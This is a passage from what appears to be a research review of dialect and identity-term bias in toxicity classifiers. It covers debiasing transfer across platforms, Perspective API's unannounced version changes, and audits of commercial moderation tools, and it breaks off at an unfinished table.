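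The published counts for each group contain errors. For HateXplain, Maronikolakis and colleagues list 1,103 posts in total that their gender classifier labelled feminine, but 2,376 feminine posts in standard English alone. The AAE count is also 1,103, so one figure may have been copied from the other. For the Davidson dataset, they list 3,157 masculine AAE tweets but only 2,716 masculine tweets in total. These contradictions make the results by gender hard to trust. The results by dialect may be fine, but the true number of AAE posts in HateXplain is uncertain.

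### Possible explanations

The difference in hateful labels is too large to result from having few AAE posts. With 1,103 posts, the margin of error on the 15% labeled hateful is about 2 points. With only 100, it would be about 7 points, still far less than the 20-point gap with standard English. The gap in neutral labels is less certain, because with 100 posts the margin on the 46% labeled neutral would be about 10 points.

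The mix of platforms is a more promising explanation. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, report the labels separately for Twitter and Gab, and Gab posts are far more often hateful. If most AAE posts came from Twitter and most standard English posts from Gab, AAE would look less hateful even if raters treated both dialects the same. The third row below is a calculation of the mix that would give the observed share of hateful AAE posts, leaving out posts on which all three raters disagreed:

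| Posts | Neutral | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Twitter posts | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| All Gab posts | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Expected for a mix of 83% Twitter and 17% Gab | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| Actual AAE posts | 46% | 39% | 15% |

Platform mix could therefore explain the whole difference in hateful labels, but not the difference in offensive labels, because any mix of the two platforms gives an offensive rate between 26% and 30%, well below the observed 39%. If the 83% is about right, AAE posts are also labelled neutral 12 percentage points less often than expected from their platforms. Despite the apparent reversal, the pattern would then be the same as in the Twitter datasets, with fewer AAE posts labelled neutral and more labelled offensive. This is conjecture, since Maronikolakis and colleagues did not split the AAE posts by platform. Anyone who knows each post's platform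 could test it quickly.

Keyword collection probably explains part of the contrast with the Founta dataset. Most Founta tweets are a random sample, whereas every HateXplain post contains a listed word, so a smaller share of the standard English posts in HateXplain are neutral (38%, compared with 81% in Founta). But the Davidson tweets also came from a keyword search, and only 3% of the AAE tweets there are neutral. Keyword collection alone therefore doesn't produce the HateXplain pattern, though the choice of keywords might. No one has tested this by collecting posts from both platforms in several ways.

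Errors by the dialect model could also contribute. Slurs against Arabs and Jews are among the words that most often led a BERT classifier to call AAE posts in HateXplain hateful. This suggests that the dialect model may have classified some ordinary Gab posts as AAE, though AAE speakers can use those slurs too. Such errors would raise the share of hateful AAE posts, so they can't explain why it is low. Misclassified Twitter posts, however, could raise the neutral share. Maronikolakis and colleagues report no human check of the dialect labels on Gab.

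Another untested explanation is that the two sets of raters understood hate speech differently. Mathew and colleagues argue that casual use of the n-word ending in "a" can be offensive without being hate speech. If their instructions conveyed this view, their raters may have chosen "offensive" for AAE posts that Founta's raters would have called hateful.

### Later evidence from outside Twitter

Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested toxicity classifiers on 500 tweets, automatic captions from YouTube film reviews, and transcripts of interviews with Black and white Americans. They counted expressions from a dictionary of African American English and estimated how these affected toxicity scores, controlling for features such as swearing and parts of speech.

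| Classifier | Tweets | YouTube captions | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Higher scores | Higher scores | Higher scores |
| Detoxify | Higher scores | No significant effect | Higher scores |
| Detoxify Unbiased | No significant effect | Higher scores | Higher scores |

Only Perspective showed the same result on all three sources. Detoxify Unbiased, a version of Detoxify meant to be less biased, looked fair on tweets but not on the other two sources, so testing it only on tweets would have been misleading.

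However, the dictionary is a weak measure of dialect. The 250 tweets in mainstream English contained 259 "AAE expressions", about one per tweet, and white interviewees used slightly more of them per interview than Black interviewees. Many entries must be ordinary words with an extra meaning in AAE. The texts also had no human toxicity labels, and the film reviews and interviews are speech, which differs from written comments.

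Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters, including toxicity filters, that developers use to remove unsuitable text from language models' training data. Thirteen gave worse scores to web pages classified as AAE than to those classified as white-aligned English. But the AAE pages all scored above 0.8 on the dialect model, and the human check found AAE features in less than a third of texts in that range. The result may therefore be due more to pages full of rappers' names than to AAE. A second test avoided this problem by using real interviews with AAE speakers, and 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep these than AAE tweets or hip-hop lyrics. So filters can treat the same dialect quite differently depending on where the text comes from.

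Location seems to affect classifier performance less predictably. *Measuring Geographic Performance Disparities of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Lwowski, Rad and Rios, 2022) tested classifiers on more than 14,000 examples from 15 cities. The classifiers wrongly flagged some African American English as offensive, but their performance in a city was not correlated with the size of its minority population.

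*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that dialect itself affects toxicity judgements. It tested 19 language models on 20 messages written for the study, each in both standard English and African American English (AAE) with the same content. Eighteen of the models labelled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average difference was 9 percentage points. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones may do better.

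This design needs no dialect model, and neither keyword sampling nor a difference in topic can explain the gap. But 20 invented messages can't show how large the gap would be on a real platform, where AAE speakers may use fewer of these features in each comment.

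## Whether reducing bias on one platform reduces it on another

A site that finds identity-term or dialect bias in its classifier may not have enough labelled comments to correct it. It could adopt a classifier that another team has already treated for bias, and either run it unchanged or train it further on the site's own comments. For identity-term bias, the evidence is fairly encouraging for running the classifier unchanged and mixed for training it further. Nearly all of this evidence comes from BERT-like models.

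### Three methods

The simplest method, which Dixon and colleagues used on Wikipedia comments, is to add harmless examples until comments with an identity term are toxic no more often than the base rate. If 60 of 100 comments containing "gay" are toxic and the base rate is 10%, developers need 500 more harmless comments (60/600 = 10%). On a site with the same base rate where only 10 of 100 such comments are toxic, they need none, and adding the same 500 would make "gay" look like a sign that a comment is harmless (10/600 ≈ 2%).

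A second method penalises reliance on identity terms during training. Jin and colleagues used a simpler version of the penalty that Kennedy and colleagues had tried on Gab:

loss = ordinary classification loss + α Σ φ(w, x)²

Here φ(w, x) is the change in the model's prediction when identity term w is deleted from comment x, and the sum covers every listed term in the comment. If deleting "Muslim" lowers a score from 0.7 to 0.3, φ is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.16α. To reduce dialect bias, the team replaced the identity terms with 50 words typical of AAE and strongly associated with toxic labels.

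Adversarial training hides group information from the classifier. An encoder turns each comment into a list of numbers, and a classifier turns those numbers into a toxicity score. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the group from the same numbers, for instance whether the comment is in AAE. The goal is:

min (encoder, classifier) max (adversary) [classification loss − adversary's loss]

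Training improves the adversary's predictions of dialect while changing the encoder to make them worse. If it succeeds, the adversary can no longer predict the dialect from the encoder's output. Jin and colleagues print a plus sign in this formula, but their description requires a minus. On Gab and Stormfront, where the aim was to hide mentions of identity groups, the method produced classifiers that barely worked. This is unsurprising because a model that can't identify posts about Muslims can hardly detect hatred of Muslims.

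### Treating one dataset, then training on another

Jin and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a bias reduction transfers. They trained RoBERTa on one dataset with the penalty, replaced its final layer, and then trained the whole model on a second dataset without any bias treatment. They also repeated the process without the penalty in the first stage, to separate the penalty's effect from the effect of the extra data.

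The table shows averages and standard deviations over six runs. Lower is better for the gap and the template score, and higher is better for the share of harmless newspaper sentences passed.

| Training | Gap on the site's own comments (points) | Template score | Newspaper sentences passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab only | 46.4 ± 2.5 | 20.0 ± 5.7 | 72.1% ± 7.3 |
| Stormfront untreated, then Gab | 47.5 ± 4.6 | 14.0 ± 0.8 | 66.7% ± 10.6 |
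| Stormfront treated, then Gab | 42.7 ± 3.8 | 12.2 ± 3.3 | 75.3% ± 4.8 |
| Gab only, treated | 29.3 ± 1.2 | 4.2 ± 1.6 | 81.2% ± 11 |
| Stormfront only | 18.1 ± 2.7 | 11.5 ± 5.1 | 73.1% ± 10 |
| Gab untreated, then Stormfront | 17.8 ± 2.2 | 8.3 ± 2.5 | 77.0% ± 1.1 |
| Gab treated, then Stormfront | 18.0 ± 2.5 | 6.9 ± 1.1 | 81.2% ± 1.1 |
| Stormfront only, treated | 13.4 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 0.4 | 83.7% ± 8.0 |

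Treatment helped most clearly on newspaper sentences in the transfer from Gab to Stormfront, where it added 4.2 points and the runs varied by only about one point. From Stormfront to Gab, it added 8.6 points over untreated transfer, but the runs varied so much that this could be chance. The 3.3-point advantage over training on Gab alone is even weaker evidence of a benefit.

On the template test, most of the improvement came from the extra data. Training on Stormfront first, without the treatment, lowered the Gab score from 20.0 to 14.0, and adding the treatment lowered it further to 12.2.

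Treated transfer did worst on each site's own comments, which matter most to its users. It reduced the gap on Gab by 3.7 points, about a fifth of the reduction from direct treatment, and didn't reduce the gap on Stormfront. This test has the fewest examples, but direct treatment reduced the gap on the same comments, so the test can detect an improvement of that size. However, direct treatment lowered F1 by 6 points on Gab and 2 on Stormfront, while treated transfer didn't lower it on either site.

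Ordinary training on new posts apparently restores most of the bias even when the posts come from the same site, so the change of platform may not be the cause. When the team treated a model for bias on half of the Gab data and then trained it normally on the other half, the gap was 34.3 points, compared with 35.6 for a model trained only on the second half. Applying the treatment directly to the second half reduced the gap to 18.7 points.

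One remedy is to freeze the encoder so that later training can't change it. This reduced the gap to 37.7 points in the move from Stormfront to Gab, but increased it to 25.0 points in the move from Gab to Stormfront. Freezing the encoder also lowered accuracy in both directions.

Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023), in *PEFTDebias*, added a small set of parameters to BERT, trained them on Gab posts in which they had swapped racial terms, and then froze them while training the rest of the model. On Gab, this reduced the false positive difference from 1.01 to between 0.54 and 0.78, depending on the type of parameters. (The figure is presumably a sum over terms, since a single difference can't exceed 1.) On a second hate speech dataset, the difference went from 0.34 to between 0.31 and 0.34. This is a reduction of at most 9%, compared with 23% to 47% on Gab, although the paper describes the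 transfer as effective.

### Dialect bias and several biases at once

Jin and colleagues treated a model for dialect bias on the Founta tweets, then trained it on the Davidson tweets. They tested it on 20,000 AAE tweets from the 2013 collection, which they assumed were all harmless. In a sample they checked, 93% were clearly harmless.

| Training | AAE tweets passed |
|---|---|
| Davidson only | 78.8% ± 0.3 |
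| Founta untreated, then Davidson | 79.0% ± 1.1 |
| Founta with penalty, then Davidson | 80.3% ± 0.2 |
| Founta with adversarial training, then Davidson | 81.2% ± 0.2 |
| Davidson only, with penalty | 76.6% ± 1.5 |
| Davidson only, with adversarial training | 77.5% ± 0.9 |

Treatment to reduce bias on the Founta dataset kept about two in every hundred African American English (AAE) tweets from being flagged as toxic, while direct treatment on the Davidson dataset caused slightly more to be flagged. The test had no tweets in white-aligned English, so the gap between dialects may not have changed. The improvement also didn't appear between two halves of the Founta dataset, where the treated models left 69% and 71% of the AAE tweets unflagged, compared with 74% for a model trained only on the second half.

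Both datasets come from Twitter, so this isn't evidence of transfer between platforms. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* lists only these two datasets in its selection of studies on reducing racial bias.

Treating several biases at once was unreliable. Jin and colleagues treated one model for identity-term bias on Stormfront and dialect bias on Founta, then trained it on Gab. It passed 68% or 66% of newspaper sentences, depending on the method, compared with 72% for an untreated model. With adversarial training for dialect, the template score also worsened, rising from 12.4 to 21.3. Treating a model on Gab and Founta before training it on Stormfront worked better, raising the share of newspaper sentences passed from 77% to 84% or 85%. But when the team added a third task, predicting people's occupations without gender bias, the gap on Stormfront comments rose from 16.7 points to 21.2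 or 18.6, depending on the method.

### Running a treated classifier unchanged

Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, tested whether reducing bias on one platform reduces it on others without further training. They used datasets of posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront that defined hate speech similarly and were not built from keyword searches. Two annotators reviewed the 200 words and word fragments most associated with hate across the four platforms and picked out about 40 that merely named or suggested a group, such as "muslim", "gay" and "women".

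The team then trained three versions of BERT on each platform, one on the original posts, one on posts with these words deleted, and one on posts with each of these words replaced by the same placeholder. They tested all three on unaltered posts. The placeholder worked best, perhaps because deleting the words leads the model to associate neighbouring words with hate instead.

The table gives the false positive rate, in percent, for test posts that contain one of the words, before and after masking:

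| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Twitter | Tested on Gab | Tested on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 11 → 8 | 10 → 8 | 20 → 10 | 16 → 7 |
| Twitter | 30 → 13 | 11 → 5 | 42 → 24 | 40 → 12 |
| Gab | 29 → 15 | 10 → 3 | 31 → 14 | 38 → 13 |
| Stormfront | 18 → 14 | 6 → 4 | 26 → 18 | 16 → 10 |

Masking lowered the rate in all twelve transfers between platforms. It cut the average by about half both on other platforms, from 23.6% to 11.8%, and on the training platform, from 17.4% to 9.1%. Deleting the words instead lowered the average on other platforms only to 17.2%.

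This is the best evidence that a reduction in identity-term bias can carry over, but the test conditions were favourable. The word list drew on training posts from all four platforms, including the one that was supposed to be new to each classifier. A site whose users refer to groups in other ways would benefit less.

Ramponi and Tonelli also don't give a false positive rate for posts without the words, so part of the drop could come from classifiers that flag less of everything. F1 on other platforms fell by 2 points on average, but by 6 when classifiers trained on Reddit were tested on Stormfront. There, the masking that kept some harmless posts from being flagged may also have made the classifiers miss some hateful ones.

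A low false positive rate on the platform a classifier was trained on also did not guarantee a low rate on another. The treated Twitter classifier wrongly flagged 5% of harmless posts that mention identity groups on Twitter and 24% on Gab. The treatment had reduced the Gab rate from 42%, but a site might reasonably refuse to use a classifier that wrongly flags about a quarter of such posts.

### When a treatment fails on other tweets

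In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) found dialect bias harder to reduce, even within Twitter. They tried two automatic approaches on the Founta dataset. In the first, a simple model predicts toxicity from suspect features alone, such as swear words or estimated dialect. The main model trains alongside it and learns mostly what those features don't predict. The second trains a model on only a selected third of the tweets, such as those hardest for a classifier to label.

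They compared these with a method that corrects the labels. The language model GPT-3 rewrote toxic AAE tweets in white-aligned English, and if a classifier rated the new version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and they agreed with 84% of a sample of 50.

The first column of figures comes from the Founta test set. The others come from a separate set of 12,000 tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. Those tweets have no toxicity labels, so those columns show the share flagged as toxic.

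| Training | False positive rate, AAE tweets | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| Alongside a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
| Hardest third of tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

Training on the hardest tweets appeared to reduce bias on the Founta test set, but on the other tweets the ratio between the two groups of authors got worse. Only the corrected labels clearly helped on both. Small differences here call for caution, because only about 1,100 of the 12,000 tweets would be by African American authors if their share of tweets matches their share of survey participants.

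Attempts to reduce bias tied to particular words also had mixed results. Pairing the main model with one that saw only swear words lowered the false positive rate for tweets with swearing from 65% to 44%, but overall accuracy fell from 94% to 90%, and the false positive rate for tweets that mention minorities rose from 10% to 14%. Training on the hardest third of the examples instead lowered the rate for tweets that mention minorities to 6% with no loss of accuracy. Ramponi and Tonelli tried a related filter that kept the most ambiguous third, and the average false positive rate on other platforms rose from 23.6% to 26.0%.

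Zhou and colleagues also tried the paired approach on the Davidson tweets, with a simple model that took both swear words and identity terms as input. The false positive rate rose from 25% to 29% for tweets with ordinary identity terms and from 64% to 73% for tweets with swear words, but fell from 57% to 43% for tweets with slurs and similar terms. The published percentages fit groups of 28, 11 and 7 harmless tweets. If those were the group sizes, each change comes from a single tweet, and the increases are weak evidence that the approach fails to transfer.

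### Better on one measure, worse on another

Even on one dataset, whether a treatment works can depend on the measure. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) compared three ways of training a small BERT-like model on Civil Comments: ordinary training; reweighting, which gives more weight to comments from rarer groups; and Group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of whichever group the model currently handles worst.

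One measure was calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's scores and the share of comments that are actually toxic. If a classifier gives 100 comments a score of 0.8, about 80 of them should be toxic. The table covers comments that mention Muslims, and "background" means comments that mention no identity group.

| Measure | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC (higher is better) | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
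| Error rate at a threshold of 0.5, minus background | 9.3 points | 6.9 points | 7.0 points |
| Calibration error, minus background | 0.06 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Calibration error, background | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Harmless comments that score above 0.9 | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Reweighting and Group DRO both improved the ranking of comments, but a site that deletes every comment scored above 0.9 would delete about ten times as many harmless comments about Muslims after reweighting. Group DRO removed the calibration difference between groups mainly by making the scores unreliable for all groups, which would make it harder for a site to choose which uncertain cases to send to moderators. Setting aside the least confident 30% of decisions cut the error rate from 5.4% to 0.8% with ordinary training but raised it with Group DRO.

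Surana also reports that ordinary training leaves a hidden calibration problem for every identity group. This is less certain, because calibration error tends to look larger in small samples, even for a perfectly calibrated model. The difference ranged from 0.03 for the largest group (566 comments about women) to 0.13 for the smallest (83 comments about Jewish people). The changes between training methods are more convincing, because all three methods were tested on the same comments.

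Only the ordinary model was tested on a second dataset, HateXplain, where its AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.56. Part of that fall must come from the labels, because the test counted HateXplain's "offensive" posts as non-toxic. Nobody has tested whether the gains in ranking, or the new errors at high scores, would appear on another platform. In Adragna and colleagues' experiment, a treated model came to rely on comment length, which gives some reason to doubt that the gains would carry over.

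### What theory can guarantee

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, proved a limit on how unfair a fixed classifier can become when the data change:

unfairness on new data ≤ unfairness on old data + Σ L_g B_g

B_g is the most that the comments and labels for group g can change, and L_g is the fastest that unfairness can grow as they change. Calculating the bound requires knowing both numbers.

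A bound of the same form is easy to work out for false positive rates. In the earlier example, the mix of self-descriptions, political arguments and reclaimed slurs was 70/25/5 on platform A and 20/40/40 on platform B, so half of the harmless comments would have to change type to turn one mix into the other. At worst, the classifier passes all the comments that disappear and flags all those that replace them, which raises the false positive rate by 50 points. With a gap of 1 point on A, the gap on B can therefore be at most 51 points, and it was actually 19.

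Besides being loose, such a bound is hard to apply between platforms. To know how much the labels have changed, a site needs labelled comments of its own, and with those it can measure the gap directly. It could estimate the shift from unlabelled comments if identical text got the same label on both platforms (covariate shift), but the same comment containing "queer" may be toxic on a general forum and friendly on an LGBTQ one. The bound also covers only a fixed classifier, so it doesn't apply to one that a site trains further. Finally, it limits the total unfairness but not the benefit of treatment, since a treated classifier may start with a smaller gap but be more sensitive to a change in the data.

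Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness* that, under certain conditions, training a model to treat similar inputs alike keeps it accurate on new data. One condition is again that the relation between text and label stays the same, an assumption that fails when community norms differ.

### Checks before relying on a treated classifier

A site therefore has to test a debiased classifier on a random sample of its own comments, labelled under its own rules by people who know the community. If the sample contains too few harmless comments about some group, the site can search for more and weight them by how often such comments appear on the site. It also has to test separately for dialect bias.

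The site should run the treated classifier and its untreated version on the same comments, with each threshold set on the site's own data. Suppose the untreated version wrongly flags 40 of 200 harmless comments about a group. The treated version clears 20 of those but wrongly flags 4 others, so the false positive rate falls from 20% to 12%. Only the comments on which the two versions disagree (the 20 cleared and the 4 newly flagged) add uncertainty, so the margin of error on the 8-point improvement is about 5 points. It would be about 7 points if each version were tested on a separate sample of 200.

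The same comparison should include harmless comments that don't mention the group, to show whether the gap has narrowed or the classifier just flags fewer comments overall. It should also include toxic comments, since a classifier can reduce false positives by missing abuse. If the site deletes high-scoring comments automatically, someone should read the highest-scoring harmless comments. If the site trains the classifier further on its own labels, it should then repeat all of these tests, because training on new posts from Gab was enough to bring back most of the gap there.

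## General-purpose moderation tools used on many platforms

A site that can't train or debias its own classifier can send comments to a ready-made moderation service and get scores back. Perspective API has been the most influential of these services. It scores comments from news sites, forums and social networks, so researchers can compare bias across platforms using a single classifier, provided the version stays the same. Jigsaw changed Perspective over the years, mostly without announcing the changes.

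### How one classifier reached so many sites

Perspective grew out of Jigsaw's collaboration with Wikimedia, which produced Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia labels. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, when platforms were under growing pressure to deal with abuse. It was free, fast and easy to use, and it eventually covered 18 languages, with 38 million training records. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Its users included the New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for publishers. In *Toxic Bias* (2023), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues also list Reddit, El País and the gaming platform Faceit as users. They name Wikipedia and the New York Times among the sources of Perspective's training comments.

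Researchers adopted Perspective just as readily. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for judging other classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions, and 29 to filter the text used to train language models. The remaining 18 were critiques of the tool. In the 50 studies of online discussions, any bias in Perspective directly biases the results. If it scores harmless mentions of gay people too highly, an LGBTQ forum will look more toxic than a football forum with the same amount of abuse.

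Perspective's length limit could also create a false difference between platforms. The tool scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation didn't mention. Nearly all tweets fit within that limit, but many comments on news sites don't. An identity term after the cutoff couldn't raise the comment's score, so Perspective could look less biased on a news site just because people write more there.

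### Measuring a bias without knowing its cause

Suppose Perspective wrongly flags 30% of harmless comments in African American English (AAE) and 10% of other harmless comments. Anyone with labelled comments can measure this 20-point gap, but the scores would be the same whether AAE words were more common in toxic training comments, raters misread the dialect, or the instructions told raters to treat certain words as toxic regardless of who used them.

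Researchers with the training data and the raters' instructions could check each cause separately, as Dixon and colleagues did for the mix of comments and Sap and colleagues did for what raters know about dialect. Outsiders can't do this for Perspective, because Jigsaw never fully documented its sources, its raters or how the raters worked. Jigsaw released the Wikipedia and Civil Comments data, but these total about 2 million comments, roughly 5% of the 38 million records.

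This makes it hard to predict whether the bias will appear on a new site, or to choose a remedy. Adding harmless examples might correct an unbalanced mix of comments, but it would do little about raters who misread AAE if the same raters labelled the new examples.

### When a new version looks like a new platform

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users version numbers and warned them that scores might change unannounced. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. Its creators had picked equal numbers of sentences from four ranges of Perspective scores, then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation for testing language models.

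| | Published scores (2020) | Rescored, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts scoring above 0.5 | 21,744 (22%) | 11,676 (12%) |
| Average prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | About 25,000 | 5,228 |

By these counts, the number of toxic prompts fell by 46%, although the paper reports 49%. If one team had scored Reddit comments in 2020 and another had scored similar text from a news site in 2023, Reddit would have looked almost twice as toxic.

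A false positive gap can change in the same way. Suppose the old version wrongly flags 30% of harmless comments about Muslims and 10% of all harmless comments, while the new version flags 12% and 4%. The gap is then 20 points on a platform scored with the old version and 8 points on one scored with the new version, even if people post identical comments on both. Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective's model and found that real updates can change the bias a great deal.

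Pozzobon and colleagues also found changes in model rankings when they rescored existing output from 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was about six months old. The share of output rated toxic changed for 13 models, which shifted the rank of 24 of the 37. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

The simplest precaution is to score text from all platforms at the same time. For projects that run for years, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a fixed control set of texts. If its scores change, the project's older data needs rescoring.

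### What the score archive makes possible

Jigsaw plans to close Perspective on 31 December 2026, after which rescoring will be impossible. To preserve a record of its behavior, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between 22 May and 28 August 2026. Each record has the time of scoring and six scores, including toxicity, insult and identity attack. The archive leaves out the texts, so researchers have to match its record numbers to the original datasets.

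It allows several comparisons that nobody seems to have published:

| Data in the archive | Records | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 39,564 | False positive gaps on YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, with the same questionnaire and annotator pool |
| HateXplain | 19,192 | The same comparison for Twitter and Gab |
| Civil Comments and Wikipedia comments | 1,968,756 and 159,117 | News sites against Wikipedia, though with different labels |
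| RealToxicityPrompts | 198,231 | Change between the 2020, 2023 and 2026 versions |

The Measuring Hate Speech comparison looks most useful, because its labels are comparable across platforms. Results on Civil Comments and Wikipedia need more caution, because Jigsaw developed its models on both and Perspective probably makes fewer mistakes there than on an unfamiliar site.

The archive doesn't list the Founta, Stormfront or Gab Hate Corpus datasets, which supplied much of the evidence on identity-term and dialect bias. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to add these datasets or test how a flagged comment's score changes when "gay" is replaced with "straight". The timestamps also can't rule out another unannounced update during the three months of scoring.

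### Five commercial tools on four datasets

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to Perspective and four other commercial services in 2024. They used Civil Comments, HateXplain, a corpus of posts with implied stereotypes (SBIC), and ToxiGen's partly machine-written statements about minorities. These are the false positive rates:

| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | SBIC | HateXplain |
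|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.2% | 3.3% | 21.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 17.1% | 9.0% | 41.1% |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 7.5% | 12.9% | 44.2% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 20.4% | 32.0% | 61.2% |
| Google | 39.1% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 76.8% |

Google's service did worst on every dataset, while the best service varied. Perspective's false positive rate was 35 times as high on HateXplain as on ToxiGen, where it was 1.2%. Much of this difference must come from how the datasets were built. HateXplain came from a keyword search, so even its harmless posts look suspicious. For the overall results on ToxiGen and Civil Comments, the auditors kept only texts on which all the annotators agreed, which removes the hardest cases. The 1.2% rate is also unimpressive because Perspective missed 75% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen.

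The ranking of identity groups also changed. The next table gives each service's pinned AUC, which measures how well the service ranks hateful text above harmless text in an even mix of comments about a given group and comments from the whole dataset.

| Group | OpenAI, Civil Comments | OpenAI, HateXplain | Perspective, Civil Comments | Perspective, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 80% | 84% | 91% | 76% |
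| Female | 79% | 86% | 94% | 89% |
| Jewish | 77% | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| Muslim | 74% | 93% | 89% | 90% |
| Black | 73% | 88% | 87% | 77% |
| LGBTQIA+ | 72% | 95% | 86% | 89% |

OpenAI's order of groups is almost exactly reversed between the two datasets. Comments about LGBTQIA+ people had its lowest score on Civil Comments and its highest on HateXplain, so two auditors who each had only a different one of these datasets would have drawn opposite conclusions.

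Some of the reversal may be an artefact, because uneven base rates can distort pinned AUC. The auditors say they avoided this by balancing hateful and harmless texts, but the accuracy and error rates they report for HateXplain are consistent with each other only if about 59% of the posts were hateful. The HateXplain group results also come from 1,748 posts, fewer than 300 per group on average. Even with samples of that size, a swing from 72% to 95% is unlikely to be due to chance.

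A second experiment gave more consistent results. The auditors replaced identity terms with terms for the dominant group in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain posts. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score on all five services and in both kinds of sentence. The effect of the terms therefore carried over, even though the ranking of groups did not. This is to be expected if error rates depend on the whole comment and who labelled it, as well as on the identity term.

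Some of the dataset labels were doubtful. Two of the researchers read a sample of the ToxiGen and HateXplain texts counted as Perspective's false positives. They judged 13% of the sample to be hateful and were unsure about another 11%.

### Comments and film plots

Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, compared two broader kinds of text. One was user-written posts and comments, more than 80% of them from Civil Comments. The other was text relevant to AI writing tools, mostly plot summaries of films and television episodes. For tools that return a yes or no, their measure is:

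speech suppression = false positive rate for the group ÷ false positive rate for all texts

For tools that return scores, the comparison uses the median score of harmless texts instead of the false positive rate. A value of 2 means twice the usual rate or score. The table shows the worst-affected of nine groups.

| Tool | User-written text | AI-related text |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | LGBT (1.58) | Non-Christian religions (1.20) |
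| Google | Non-Christian religions (1.21) | Non-Christian religions (3.50) |
| OpenAI, scores | Non-Christian religions (3.37) | Women (2.16) |
| OpenAI, flags | Non-Christian religions (2.19) | Men (6.44) |
| Llama Guard 2 | White people (2.33) | Non-Christian religions (1.79) |
| Claude 3 Haiku with a moderation prompt | White people (1.97) | Men (3.10) |

The worst-affected group changed in five of the six rows. Taken literally, the OpenAI row for flags means that harmless AI-related text about men was more than six times as likely to be flagged as the average harmless text.

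That figure is probably weak evidence about men. Of the 988 AI-related texts about men, 567 came from a small OpenAI test set that supplied 5% of the AI-related texts overall. The researchers tagged that set with word lists, and the list for men included "dick", "prick" and "motherfucker". So they were largely comparing film summaries with texts that may contain swearing.

Google's result has a similar problem. Google's service returns separate scores for 16 topics, including "religion and belief", and Anigboro and colleagues used each text's highest score on any topic. A respectful summary of a film about Ramadan could therefore get a very high score just for being about religion. The effect might be much smaller on a site that acted only on Google's "toxic" score.

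The labels for the plot summaries came from age ratings. A summary counted as harmless if its film was rated suitable for children or teenagers. A moderator would judge comments by a different standard, so although these labels seem reasonable, they add another difference between the two columns.

### The same tweet in German and English

Perspective's scores also depend on the language of the text. Nogara and colleagues translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions in late 2023. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. A site that removed every tweet scoring above 0.7 would have deleted about ten times as many in German as in translation, based on a sample of 10,000.

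Machine translation can soften insults, so the team also tested translations of Italian tweets. The English translations scored nearly the same as the originals, while the German translations showed the same inflated scores as the German tweets. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than the English summaries, although encyclopedia articles are unlikely to contain abuse.

The cause looks like a fault in the model. Ten score values, each recurring identically to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, which didn't happen elsewhere in Europe. Nogara and colleagues found no particular words or characters behind this. They also report that the inflation was worst for the highest-scoring German tweets, but this is weaker evidence because picking tweets for their high German scores tends to produce a large difference from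 any second score.

Scores are not inflated in every language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the equivalent English insult 0.97. Researchers comparing a German forum with an English one, or two sites where a minority posts in different languages, could easily mistake differences in scoring between languages for differences in how people behave.

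### An ordinary day on Twitter

Research datasets can also give a false idea of how well a tool works in normal use. For their random sample of one day's tweets, Tonneau and colleagues measured Perspective's average precision using its "identity attack" score:

| Tweets from | Research datasets | Random day |
|---|---|---|
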